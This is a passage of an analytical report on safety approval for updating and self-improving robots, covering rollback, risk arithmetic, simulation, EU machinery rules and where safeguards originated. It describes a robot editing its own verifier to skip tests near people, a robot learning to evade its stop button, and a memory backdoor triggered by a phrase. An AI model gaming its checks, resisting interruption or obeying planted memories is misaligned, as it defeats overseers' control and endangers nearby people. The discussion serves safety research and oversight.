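Zhou and colleagues say that release should cover the whole combination of model, sensors, controls, monitor and backup controller. The cart with a backup controller described earlier had to start its emergency response 1.4 metres from an obstacle when travelling at 2 metres per second. If an update raises its speed to 3 metres per second, it needs 2.25 metres to brake and travels another 0.6 metres while the monitor reacts, so the response must start 2.85 metres away. A monitor still set to trigger at 1.4 metres will act far too late, even though the monitor and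 brakes haven't changed.

The people who approve a release also need to be able to say that they don't know enough to decide. In *RoboLineage* (2026), software compares each candidate with the version it came from and recommends deploying it, holding it back, returning to an earlier version or collecting more data. The software also distinguishes a general decline in performance from failures in parts of a task that the training data barely covered. A person must confirm every deployment and every return to an earlier version.

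A maker can then release the update to a few robots first. Suppose a faulty version causes an average of one dangerous event per 1,000 days of robot use. If the maker installs it on 10,000 robots at once, it should expect about ten events on the first day. With 100 robots, it should expect about one event in the first ten days. The smaller release exposes far fewer people to the danger while the maker tests the update. But a trial without an event doesn't prove the update safe, because even this faulty version has a 37% chance of causing none in those ten days.

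Caution also delays good updates. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* suggests stricter checks where a mistake could do more harm. A change to the wording on a robot's screen could go out the same day, while one that affects its speed or grip would go through the whole procedure.

### Watching the new version and going back to the old one

After releasing an update, the maker monitors whether the robot has more stops, retries and near misses than it had with the old version. If it does, the maker rolls back to the old version. Qin and colleagues tested rollback by adding sensor noise, delays and unfamiliar object positions after an update. The robot returned to a safe, working state in about 80% of attempts.

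Preparation makes a large difference. Qin and colleagues estimated that the success rate would fall to 58% without the advance check that rollback would still work, and to 52% without monitoring after release. They calculated both figures from records of the full procedure, without rerunning the whole experiment, but a small-scale rerun of some variants gave similar results.

Even the 80% may be too high for real robots. The simulator could restore the robot's earlier position instantly, but a real arm may be holding a heavy part above a bench when the old software is restored. The arm has to reach a safe position before anyone switches versions.

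Rollback also can't undo an injury or repair a worn joint. If an update makes the arm move so roughly that a gearbox loosens, rollback will put the old software in control of a damaged arm that nobody has tested it on. Zhou and colleagues make the same point about mechanical faults and changed friction. After a rollback prompted by rough movement, a technician should inspect the arm before it returns to work. Rollback can keep a bad update from injuring a second person, but preventing the first injury still depends on the force limit, the scanner or the emergency stop.

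### How small risks add up over a year

Frequent updates make approval harder because each one brings a new chance of harm. Let V₁ be a safety violation while the first version is in use, V₂ a violation under the second, and so on up to version K. If the chance of each violation is at most δ₁, δ₂ and so on, then

P(V₁ or V₂ or … or V_K) ≤ δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_K

Zhou and colleagues use this rule because it holds even when the violations are related. If a robot gets an update every day and each carries a risk of at most 0.1%, the yearly risk could be as high as 365 × 0.1% = 36.5%. If the daily risks are independent and all exactly 0.1%, it is 30.6%.

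If a robot updates itself daily and the year's 1% risk limit is divided equally among the versions, the risk from each version can be at most 0.0027%. A tester needs about 110,000 trials without a failure to be 95% confident that a version meets this limit. Each trial has to represent everything the robot does before its next update, so the testing amounts to about 110,000 days of use, or 300 years.

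| Updates | Risk allowed per version | Failure-free trials per version | Testing in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every day | 0.0027% | 110,000 trials of a day | 110,000 robot-years |
| Every week | 0.019% | 15,600 trials of a week | 15,600 robot-years |
| Every month | 0.083% | 3,600 trials of a month | 3,600 robot-years |
| Once a year | 1% | 300 trials of a year | 300 robot-years |

Each version needs about 300 robot-years of testing however long it stays in use, so updating monthly instead of daily cuts total testing by a factor of 30. A fleet of 10,000 robots would accumulate 300 robot-years in 11 days, but the people around those robots would be part of the test. A 1% yearly risk isn't especially strict, since the same fleet would injure about 100 people a year if every violation injured someone.

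The most practical solution is to leave part of the robot's protection unchanged. Suppose a separate scanner stops the robot before 999 of every 1,000 dangerous movements, and updates can't alter the scanner. The new version could then attempt a dangerous movement on up to 2.7% of days without raising the yearly risk above 1%. Checking that it stays within that limit takes about 110 failure-free robot-days, which 20 robots can complete in less than a week. The evidence for the scanner remains valid from one version to the next, provided the scanner's failures are independent of the robot's and the update doesn't make the robot faster or extend its reach.

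Zhou and colleagues propose a similar way to reduce testing, which they call selective reassessment. Engineers work out which earlier assumptions an update has broken, repeat the tests that relied on them and reuse the other results. This can save a lot of time, but it depends on the engineers noticing every assumption. In the cart example, somebody has to realise that a faster driving model affects the monitor's switching distance.

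A robot that experiments on itself also creates risk while testing changes it later rejects. If it physically tries 20 changes for each one it keeps, and each trial has a 0.1% chance of hurting someone, the chance of an injury per kept change is about 2%. Assessing only the final version would leave out this risk.

### What simulation can replace

Simulation can supply enough trials. A robot that does 1,000 tasks a day would do about 110 million tasks in 300 years. If one processor simulates one task per second, simulating them all takes about three and a half years, or a little over a day on 1,000 processors. Simulation can also test what the robot does when a person steps in front of it, without putting anyone at risk.

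But a simulator can only reveal the dangers it includes. If half of the robot's dangerous failures come from worn cables and the simulator has no worn cables, 110 million simulated tasks without a failure give no information about that half. A failure in simulation is therefore a good reason to reject or investigate an update, but success only justifies a restricted physical trial.

Approval tests can also easily leave out time, because many simulators pause while an AI model decides what to do. Dong and colleagues' RT-Safe test compared paused simulations with ones in which the world kept moving. The robots completed about the same share of tasks, 91.3% with pauses and 94.1% without. But collisions were 12.3 times as common without pauses, and the share of tasks finished without any safety event fell from 19.8% to 0.7%. An approval test that recorded only task success in a paused simulator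 would not detect these safety problems.

Physical trials can make simulations better. In SimEX, an AI coding agent corrects the simulator after each physical trial until the simulator reproduces what happened, then uses the corrected version to screen the next repair. This should reduce the number of physical trials each repair needs, but can't eliminate them, because correcting the simulator requires real results. Zhou and colleagues accept simulated results as evidence that a robot has improved, but not as sufficient evidence that a particular machine is safe to operate.

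### When the approval procedure can change too

Most robots that adapt themselves don't change their rules for accepting changes. Among the systems they reviewed, Dong and colleagues name only one that does, MEMENTO, which revises the program that scores candidates. A system that does this needs protection beyond what ordinary updates require.

Zhou and colleagues call the robot's own acceptance test the verifier. Suppose a verifier runs 100 tests, ten of them with a person nearby. Those ten are slow and updates rarely fail them, so the robot revises the verifier to leave them out. More updates now pass, and they pass sooner. This counts as an improvement under the revised verifier, even if the robot has become worse at avoiding people.

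An outside evaluator prevents this because the robot has no access to the evaluator's tests. The evaluator judges the revised verifier by the same kind of matched comparison that would show recursive gain. One robot improves under the old verifier and an identical robot improves under the new one. The evaluator then tests both, including near people. Whoever runs the comparison must set the safety criteria beforehand, since they could otherwise relax them after a disappointing result.

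Keeping the tests secret isn't quite enough. If the robot learns whether each candidate passed, it can keep trying until one passes by luck. If 20 candidates are all slightly too dangerous and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Zhou and colleagues recommend fresh tests or a statistical correction when earlier results have influenced the choice of candidate.

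That advice also helps makers of ordinary robots. Even without self-improving AI, engineers who adjust a model until it passes the same 100 tests may have fitted it to those tests. They can avoid this by reserving a separate set of tests for the final decision.

A robot that reads its own logs or memories can also be attacked through them. Dong and colleagues cite an attack on AI agents that plants a harmful memory, which looks normal until a chosen phrase triggers it. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time and barely affected normal tasks, so testing those tasks would probably not reveal it. Text in a log should therefore never be able to change a safety rule or disable a stop. This matters for any robot that stores memories, even if people approve all its software.

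| Measure | Maker's ordinary update | Robot that changes its own approval procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Record of every change, and safety comparison with the old version | Yes | Yes |
| Restricted trial, gradual release and rollback | Yes | Yes |
| Force limits and stops that updates can't alter | Yes | Yes |
| Fresh tests for the final decision | Yes, if engineers have adjusted the robot to earlier tests | Yes |
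| Evaluator beyond the robot's reach | The maker's test team can fill this role | Yes |
| Comparison of the robots that two approval procedures produce | Only if the maker changes its own procedure | Yes, for every revision |
| Separate count of harm during the robot's own experiments | Only if the robot experiments on itself | Yes |

Some mathematical guarantees exist for robots that revise themselves, but they cover only limited kinds of change. Zhou and colleagues describe a method that changes a robot's controller together with the proof that the controller is safe. The proof holds only if one of the models the robot is considering describes the world accurately, and it doesn't cover arbitrary changes to how the robot improves itself.

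### Which injuries approval could prevent

An ordinary update needs mostly the same safeguards whether or not the robot could ever improve recursively, so containment research applies well to robots that change. These safeguards are also useful when nothing is trying to defeat them. Comparing the robot before and after the update will reveal a harder grip whether an engineer chose it, a training run produced it by accident or an AI system introduced it deliberately, although a deliberate change might stay hidden until after the tests.

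The injury record gives much less support for approving updates. Most of the robots in it did not learn, and the studies identify no injury caused by a software update. Update approval would not have saved the man in the Goseong palletiser, whose colleague restarted the machine while he was inside. Some of the 35 Korean accidents from wrong operation or malfunction may have followed a change to a program, but the published totals don't show whether any did.

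The value of approval therefore depends heavily on the robot. A factory whose arms have run the same program for ten years would gain almost nothing from shadow mode, and would do better to spend the time on padlocks and faster ways to clear jams. A company that sends a new AI model every month to thousands of robots in people's homes has much more reason to use the full procedure, since one mistake can reach all of them in one night.

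## Which field the shared methods came from

Containment research deserves credit for a robot safeguard only if robots would have got it later, or not at all, without that research. Many safeguards don't meet this condition, because engineers were using them long before the founding papers on corrigibility and safe interruptibility.

### Methods that robots already had

Interlocks and emergency stops came to robots from older machinery, so they have no founding paper in robotics. Posch (2026), in *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood*, describes a Japanese plant that already had a fence interlock in 1981, which cut the robot's power when someone unhooked the fence. A maintenance worker, Kenji Urada, climbed over the fence instead, and the robot's arm crushed him. His colleagues didn't know that opening the fence would stop the robot. In 1984 an American die-casting operator crossed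 a safety rail instead of using its interlocked entrance, and the back end of a robot crushed him. Both workplaces had the right kind of safeguard, but people could get past it.

Control engineers developed Simplex, in which a simple controller takes over from a complicated one. The usual reference is Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), but Sha and three colleagues had already described Simplex in 1998 as a way to upgrade control software safely while it was running. Engineers could try a new controller because a trusted one was ready to take over. So even for update approval, where containment research looked most useful, control engineering had an earlier method.

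Barrier functions, which limit how fast a robot may use up its safety margin, also came from control engineering. Wieland and Allgöwer proposed a version in 2007. In 2014 Ames, Grizzle and Tabuada applied the method to adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead.

Containment researchers want an independent component to enforce limits on an AI system, an idea that also predates their work. Qin and colleagues trace their version partly to research on distributed computing. In Minsky and Ungureanu's "law-governed interaction" (2000), an outside mechanism enforces the rules for how programs interact, so nobody has to rely on each program to comply.

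| Method | Early example | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Fence interlock on a robot | In use by 1981 | Machinery safety |
| Simplex | Sha and colleagues, 1998 | Control engineering |
| Rules enforced from outside | Minsky and Ungureanu, 2000 | Distributed computing |
| Barrier functions | Wieland and Allgöwer, 2007 | Control engineering |
| Corrigibility | Soares and colleagues, 2015 | AI alignment |
| Safe interruptibility | Orseau and Armstrong, 2016 | AI alignment |

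The last two methods in the table came from people worried about advanced AI. Good wrote in 1970 about a machine that avoids being switched off, but offered no method an engineer could build. Riedl and Harrison credit Orseau and Armstrong with introducing the "big red button problem", in which a learning robot learns that it gets more reward when nobody can press its button. None of the older methods deals with what a robot learns from being stopped. Without containment research, robot engineers might have noticed the problem only when a robot began to avoid its supervisor.

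### What recent robot-safety work cites

*Harnessing Embodied Agents*, a 2026 paper by Qin and colleagues on checking an AI-driven robot's actions, cites no papers on corrigibility or safe interruptibility among its 73 references. Its subject matter makes it a likely place to find such citations, since it covers permission checks, human takeover and forced stops, and lists "interruptibility" among the properties that such robots need. For monitoring, emergency stops and human override, it cites ISO 10218 and ISO 13482 (a standard for personal care robots). It also cites Simplex, barrier functions and a 2015 survey of safe reinforcement learning.

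One reference list can't represent a whole field, and it can hide indirect influence, since a robotics paper may take an idea from a machine-learning paper that took it from containment research. Still, these researchers designed a layer for stopping and overriding an AI agent using almost entirely work from other fields.

The 2025 robot standard supports the same conclusion, since its limits on force and pressure came from an earlier robot document that relied largely on pain tests with volunteers. The European machinery regulation requires that people always be able to correct a machine with evolving behaviour. This sounds like corrigibility, but similar wording doesn't show where lawmakers got the idea.

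Containment research is easier to see in work on robots that improve themselves. Zhou and colleagues put recursive self-improvement at the top of their scale and keep the evaluator's tests out of the robot's reach. Palisade's experiment with the robot dog was also AI safety research from the start. Both concern what robots might do in future or did in a laboratory, so they offer little evidence of where today's factory safeguards came from.

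### An attempt at a shared agenda

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley tried to connect worries about advanced AI with the failures of ordinary machines. They defined an accident as harmful behaviour that a system's designers did not intend. They argued that such accidents can be studied without invoking superintelligence, which can make the discussion needlessly speculative. Their main example, used to illustrate five problems, was an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

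| Problem | What the cleaning robot might do | A similar problem in robot research |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Knock over a vase to finish sooner | An arm has to close a tap without tipping over a mug |
| Reward hacking | Disable its vision so that it finds no mess | A robot might drop slow safety tests from its own acceptance test |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away a phone because it can rarely check with the owner | A robot has to learn from occasional human interventions |
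| Safe exploration | Put a wet mop in an electrical outlet | A robot has to try new movements without hurting anyone |
| Distributional shift | Use its office habits on a factory floor | A failure monitor has to cope with new clutter |

The side-effects problem is an example of what the paper added. A designer can subtract points when a robot breaks a vase, but an office contains too many fragile things to list, so Amodei and colleagues considered a general penalty for changing the surroundings. Suppose a robot loses 2 points for every object that isn't where it was at the start. If someone puts three cups on a table, the robot loses 6 points unless it puts them back, so it learns to undo changes that people make.

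A better penalty compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had stood still. The cups would be on the table anyway, so the robot loses no points for them, but it still loses 2 points for breaking a vase. But Amodei and colleagues point out that standing still can be harmful, for instance when the robot is carrying a heavy box. Engineers designing an emergency stop for a humanoid have the same problem.

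They also considered penalising a robot for having too much influence, but found a problem with one measure of influence, called empowerment. Empowerment measures, in bits, how many different outcomes a robot can reliably choose between. A button that can cut the power to a million houses offers two outcomes, or 1 bit. An arm that can put a cup in any of 1,024 places has 10 bits, so it would appear more influential than the button.

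The agenda's results in robotics are mixed. Safe exploration and distributional shift have the clearest counterparts in robot research, but Amodei and colleagues acknowledged that there was already substantial work on both. They also compared one of their proposals for limiting side effects to reachability analysis, a method for working out which states a system can get into. Robot researchers would probably have continued this work without the paper.

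Side effects and reward hacking had received less attention. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) mentions two later lines of work on side effects. One tests whether simulated agents on grids avoid changes they can't reverse. In the other, inverse reward design, an agent treats its stated reward as an incomplete description of what the designer wants, which avoids side effects to some degree. These methods don't yet produce a robot that leaves every fragile object in an office alone. In the mug test, for example, the researchers had already told the learning method which object mattered.

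### What AI laboratories took from safety engineering

AI companies have openly borrowed safety methods from industries with a longer record of preventing accidents. The British nuclear industry formally introduced one such method, the safety case, in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). A safety case sets out the argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, along with the supporting evidence. For a robot cell, engineers might claim that the arm can't move while someone is inside, explain how the gate and padlocks ensure this, and attach the test records.

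Safety cases for advanced AI have attracted wide interest since 2024, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety policies. But Feakins and colleagues think these safety cases leave out much of what made the method useful in other industries. In many of them, the argument for release is that tests of the finished model found nothing wrong. An aircraft is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and test flights are only part of the evidence. Feakins and colleagues argue that if AI researchers keep the name but drop the method, the record of safety cases in other industries is no longer a reason to use them for AI.

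OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, moves the safety argument to an earlier stage by calling for structured safety documentation before any advanced reinforcement-learning run continues. The company describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is difficult. As 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a colleague must write a dissent looking for flaws in the argument, and each senior reviewer can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

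AI safety researchers have also borrowed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a way of finding hazards developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson. Older methods often start with a part that breaks, whereas analysts using STPA start with commands and examine what happens if a controller gives one wrongly, too early, too late or not at all. The palletiser death in Goseong shows why this helps. The reset button and the machine both worked, but the worker pressed the button too early because he had no signal that his colleague was still inside.

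Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, used the method to list ways people could lose control of a system that contains AI. They say their work doesn't yet fully cover systems that recursively improve themselves. So AI safety researchers have applied this established engineering method more quickly to ordinary failures of control than to recursive self-improvement, the problem that gave rise to containment research.

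Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA and two related methods to an imaginary AI company, based on what real companies have published. They found that the public documents described access controls and monitoring in detail and named someone who could widen a model's use, but named no person or group with the authority to pause or restrict a system. They acknowledge that companies may have assigned these duties without saying so. OpenAI has since filled part of this gap with its veto rule.

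The analysis also compared the speed of AI agents with a 30-minute monitoring delay. An agent that acts every five seconds would take 360 actions in that time, and even a perfect stop command would come too late to prevent them.

Outside inspection is another borrowed practice. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses aviation and nuclear power as models for auditing AI companies, and recommends checking whether a company's staff look for hidden weaknesses before those weaknesses cause an incident.

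### OpenAI's halt system

In November 2026 OpenAI announced a central system for stopping AI models in its research. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. In the process described in 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), a monitor sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and blocks the request if it doesn't. The delay occurs because the software temporarily stores earlier permissions, and OpenAI is working to shorten it.

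If Control Room fails, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until the service returns. An emergency-stop circuit that halts the motors when a wire breaks works on the same principle. OpenAI didn't necessarily copy this from machinery, since computer security also has a long tradition of refusing access when a check fails. But robots had this protection first, so they didn't get it from containment research.

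Control Room would be far too slow as an emergency stop for a robot, since a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 56 metres in 35 seconds. Refusing further output also doesn't necessarily halt a movement the robot has already begun, so a separate controller would still have to stop the motors.

A similar system could help a company withdraw a faulty AI model from thousands of robots. But the company would have to plan for the central system failing, because every robot would then lose its model at once. A cart could brake and wait, but a humanoid on a staircase would need enough software of its own to get down safely.

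### Improving a method that others invented

People who work on an adversarial problem can still improve an older method. Orseau and Armstrong showed when a robot using Q-learning would ignore interruptions, though they invented neither Q-learning, which dates from the early 1990s at the latest, nor the stop button. For their solution, Riedl and Harrison adapted a technique from attacks on machine-vision systems, in which an attacker feeds the system false images.

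Riedl and Harrison also explain why some simple fixes can fail. Engineers could turn off learning when someone presses the button, but if that ends the run, the robot still gets less reward than it would from a longer run. They could hide the button from the robot's sensors, but the robot might happen to lock a door and learn that its runs last longer when it does, without knowing that the button exists or wanting to survive. An ordinary learning robot could do this, but an engineer who expects only broken parts and careless workers has little reason to test for it.

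Containment research should get credit only for what it adds to existing safeguards. Suppose 100 people a year would be injured around a company's robots without any safeguards, and existing safeguards prevent 90 of those injuries. If containment research improves the safeguards to prevent 93, it deserves credit for preventing three injuries a year. If robot engineers would have found the same improvement four years later, it deserves credit for preventing 12 injuries in total.

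Nobody yet has good figures for this calculation. Researchers have tested safe interruptibility mainly on grids and in simulations, and the evidence for keeping a monitor's verdicts out of training comes mostly from language models. These methods have probably prevented almost no injuries so far, because few robots keep learning while they work near people. They could prevent more if home robots begin to learn from their owners every day, since the older methods were not designed for a machine that changes its behaviour in response to being stopped.

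## When one kind of safety work takes money, people or attention from the other

A containment method that prevents almost no injuries today makes ordinary robots less safe only if it takes money, people or attention from work that would have prevented more. This could happen through budgets and hiring, public attention, safety rules, or decisions within a single robot project. The evidence is much stronger for some of these than for others, and nobody has measured the combined effect.

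### Money and people

The two fields mostly have different funders. AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google fund much of the research on controlling advanced AI, and non-profit organisations fund some of the rest. Robot makers pay to design and check their machines, factory owners pay for fences and padlocks, and governments pay for accident studies.

There seem to be no published figures that compare spending on containment research with spending on robot safety, or that show how much of one would otherwise have gone to the other. Totals alone wouldn't show whether one takes money from the other. A donor who gives $1 million to containment research instead of pandemic prevention takes nothing from robot safety. But if a factory has $200,000 to make a robot cell safe and spends $50,000 of it on a monitor that looks for signs of deception, robot safety loses a quarter of its money.

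Budgets for containment research and robot safety are most likely to overlap in companies that build robots around their own AI models, where one safety department may cover both. They are also likely to overlap in university laboratories and public research grants. A useful study would ask these organisations what they cut when they began containment work, but nobody appears to have done one.

People may be harder to replace than money, because training a good safety engineer takes years. Some skills transfer, since AI safety researchers already use STPA, a hazard analysis method, so an AI laboratory could hire someone who would otherwise have worked on robot cells. But many containment researchers have a background in machine learning or philosophy, and few of them would be designing interlocks if containment research didn't exist. Working out how many engineers robot safety has lost would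 require a count of who moved from where.

### Does talk of distant danger distract people?

Frightening stories about human extinction might crowd out duller stories about people whom machines are harming now, because newspapers have limited space, ministers have limited time, and both tend to follow what everyone else is discussing. This argument is older than most of the current research on robots with large AI models. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial's call to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee also said that apocalyptic concerns must not distract policymakers, though it did not rule out catastrophic risks.

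The opposing view is that one worry about AI often strengthens another. Someone reading about runaway AI may start to ask who checks the software in a delivery robot. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* accepts that one worry sometimes crowds out another, but argues that people should generally assume claims of crowding out are false.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the argument in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The participants were 3,000 Americans recruited in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. Some read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines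 in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers.

Participants then rated what AI could cause, how likely that was within ten years, and how much it would matter. The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed the average ratings. The June experiment repeated questions from both earlier experiments.

| What people rated | Scale | Earlier experiment | June experiment |
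|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 (February) | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

Only one of these results fits the distraction argument. In May, people who had read about existential risk thought immediate harms would matter somewhat less. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and that many tests would produce three or four false positives at the usual 5% level. After they corrected for this, the May result narrowly missed significance. It did not reappear in June, when the data were consistent with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4.

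The June result is reassuring, but the experiment's design may have affected it. In May each person rated one kind of outcome, whereas in June everyone rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Seeing the immediate harms listed beside the distant ones may have reminded people to take the immediate ones seriously, and newspaper readers don't get that reminder.

Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence of distraction. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

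These experiments reveal little about budgets, because participants could rate every danger highly, while a factory has to divide limited hours among its safeguards. The participants were members of the public who answered after reading a few headlines rather than years of news coverage. The immediate harms were also ones such as bias, misinformation and job losses, so the results don't show whether talk of runaway AI makes a plant manager less careful about a safety gate. Researchers could test this by giving plant managers a fixed safety budget, showing half of them a brochure about "self-improving" robots, and comparing what the two groups buy.

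Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not led to sustained public action, and that people become more concerned when they hear about harms that affect them more directly, such as damage to jobs or mental health. If so, campaigns for containment may not draw much public attention away from robot safety.

### The European rule on "self-evolving behaviour"

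Laws can redirect safety work even when public opinion doesn't change, because companies have to pay for whatever the law requires. The clearest example is the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. It applies from 20 January 2027 and mentions machines with "self-evolving behaviour", a phrase that sounds much like recursive self-improvement.

The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023) lets most manufacturers check for themselves that a machine complies, but requires an outside assessor for six categories. Four are ordinary equipment, including lifts for servicing vehicles. The other two are safety components with fully or partly self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to ensure a safety function, and machines with such systems built in. In those machines, the assessor has to examine only the built-in system.

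The rule is limited to safety functions. Suppose a neural network moves a robot arm, while an ordinary laser scanner stops the arm when someone comes close. The scanner ensures the safety function and doesn't learn, so the arm doesn't need outside assessment under this rule. If the maker replaces the scanner with a neural network that detects people in camera images, the rule may apply.

It may not apply, though, if the network stopped learning before the maker sold it. The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", and its introductory recitals support both readings. They exclude software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and that only carries out certain programmed functions. A frozen network fits the first condition better than the second, because nobody programmed its responses one by one.

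Intertek (2025) argues that frozen networks do count, because training shaped their behaviour and can make it hard to predict. The regulation's reasons for outside assessment support this reading, since they include opacity and dependence on data, which frozen networks share. However, Intertek sells such assessments, so it would gain from a broad rule. Against this reading, the regulation requires manufacturers to assess risks from an "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour during its life, which seems to describe a machine that changes after sale.

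In *Regulierte Intelligenz*, Gorenflos López (2025) of VDMA, an association of German machine builders, describes many gradations between software that can't learn and software that keeps learning. He was unsure whether official guidance would settle the matter. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the expert group had approved four chapters of the guidance by November 2026, but the editors had not fully agreed on the one about AI safety functions. Even the finished guide won't be legally binding. A manufacturer whose person detector no longer learns therefore has to plan for an assessment it may not need.

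In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* largely removed machinery from the direct reach of the AI Act, the Union's general law on AI, so that manufacturers wouldn't face two overlapping sets of rules. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Assessors may therefore examine learned safety functions for up to eighteen months before the new requirements for those functions apply. The amendments, which IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reproduces, also don't define "self-evolving".

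### Does the rule reach the injuries that happen?

The outside assessment would have covered few, if any, of the accidents in the injury record, because most of those robots did not learn. The rest of the regulation is much more relevant to those accidents, because it addresses the repairs and jam clearing that come up so often in the American deaths. Where a machine is likely to jam, its maker must provide the devices and tools to clear the jam safely. Guards must be hard to bypass and must allow maintenance without exposing workers to more of the machine than necessary.

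The law requires an outside check for a hazard that has caused no identified injuries, while manufacturers can usually check the guards on a robot cell themselves. Stefano Boy, an engineer who chairs the group through which European authorities coordinate machinery inspections, similarly argues that the regulation's treatment of new technology leaves room for confusion and moves the law away from its main purpose, machinery safety.

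One good answer to part of this criticism is that engineers have decades of experience with interlocks and detailed standards for checking them, but much less experience with neural networks that detect people. If such a network fails to recognise a kneeling technician, the robot may crush him just as it would if a gate switch had failed, so a new kind of fault can cause the most familiar accident in the record. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) adds that robot standards assume fixed behaviour and offer no clear way to recertify a machine after it changes.

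The regulation only partly fills that gap. It requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", but the definition covers only changes that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan. A manufacturer that plans monthly updates must consider their risks in advance, but the updates don't count as substantial modifications. The regulation also covers only machines that reach the market from January 2027, so it doesn't apply to those now in factories. And it binds manufacturers, but the employer was responsible for the padlock that would have saved the man in the Goseong palletiser.

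In principle, accident figures can lead to a type of machine being added to or removed from the list of those that need outside assessment. European governments must send the Commission accident data every five years, and repeated serious accidents are one of the grounds for adding a type. The European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), draft minutes from April, records that participants called for investigations into whether the machine was at fault in each accident. A contractor was analysing the figures but could not include accidents outside work because the European injury database had an incompatible structure. A home robot could therefore hurt many people before the injuries appeared in the figures.

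Public shows are another weak spot. A recital states that displaying machines that don't meet the rules at fairs and demonstrations "would not present any safety risk", but the binding text requires measures to protect people during demonstrations. The accident in Urumqi, where a humanoid kicked a boy, happened outside Europe, but it is a good reason to take that requirement seriously.

According to the same minutes, the group wanted its guide to focus mainly on cybersecurity and AI, and gave lower priority to how the regulation interacts with the law on mobile machinery. Yet of the first four chapters to appear, one covered cybersecurity and the other three covered seat restraints, vibration and overhead power lines. The AI chapter was late. In this case, prioritizing AI did not delay the work on ordinary hazards.

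Assessment costs are a more serious concern. According to an estimate in the regulation, about 98% of machinery companies are small or medium-sized. Under the regulation, assessors should consider charging them lower fees. Baker McKenzie, a law firm, expects the wider list to increase some companies' costs, but gives no amounts. Sjoerd van der Zwaan, whose company sells products for testing software tools, argues that manufacturers will have to keep testing theirs throughout a machine's life. If a small robot maker has two safety engineers and an assessment takes one of them three months, it loses an eighth of its safety engineers' time that year.

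The maker can often avoid this burden by using a conventional scanner for the safety function. That would usually be good, because the protection then doesn't depend on a network whose failures are hard to predict. But it would be bad if the maker gave up a network that detected hands the scanner missed, just to avoid the paperwork.

Containment research isn't to blame for all of this. The recitals justify outside assessment by citing features of ordinary machine learning, and don't mention an intelligence explosion. *Embodied AI* (2025) describes the wording as an attempt to prepare the law for future machines. The rule shows how attention to learning machines can use up safety engineers' time, but it doesn't show that worries about runaway AI led to the rule.

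### Competition inside one robot project

Displacement is easier to measure in a single project, where the team has a fixed number of hours and the robot a fixed number of seconds. Suppose a team has 100 hours to test a robot's automatic stop and each trial takes two minutes (both figures are invented). The team can run the 3,000 trials from the earlier example. If the stop works every time, those trials support a failure rate below one in 1,000.

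If 20 of those hours go to people trying to trick the robot's AI model, 2,400 trials remain, and the team can claim only a failure rate below one in 800. That is a modest loss, and the attack tests may well justify it for a robot that takes spoken orders. The loss would be much greater if the 20 hours came out of time set aside for watching how workers clear jams. Two days of watching might reveal that everybody climbs over the fence, which another 600 stop trials would not show.

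False stops waste time and can send people into danger. Suppose a containment monitor causes ten false stops a day, and a worker has to enter the cell after one in five of them. Over 250 working days, that adds 500 entries. If one entry in 100,000 ends in a serious injury, the false stops cause one injury every 200 years in that cell, or one a year across 200 such cells. The monitor improves safety overall only if it prevents more injuries than that. Letting workers reset the robot from outside the cell after a false stop would remove most of the extra risk, provided they could see that the cell was empty.

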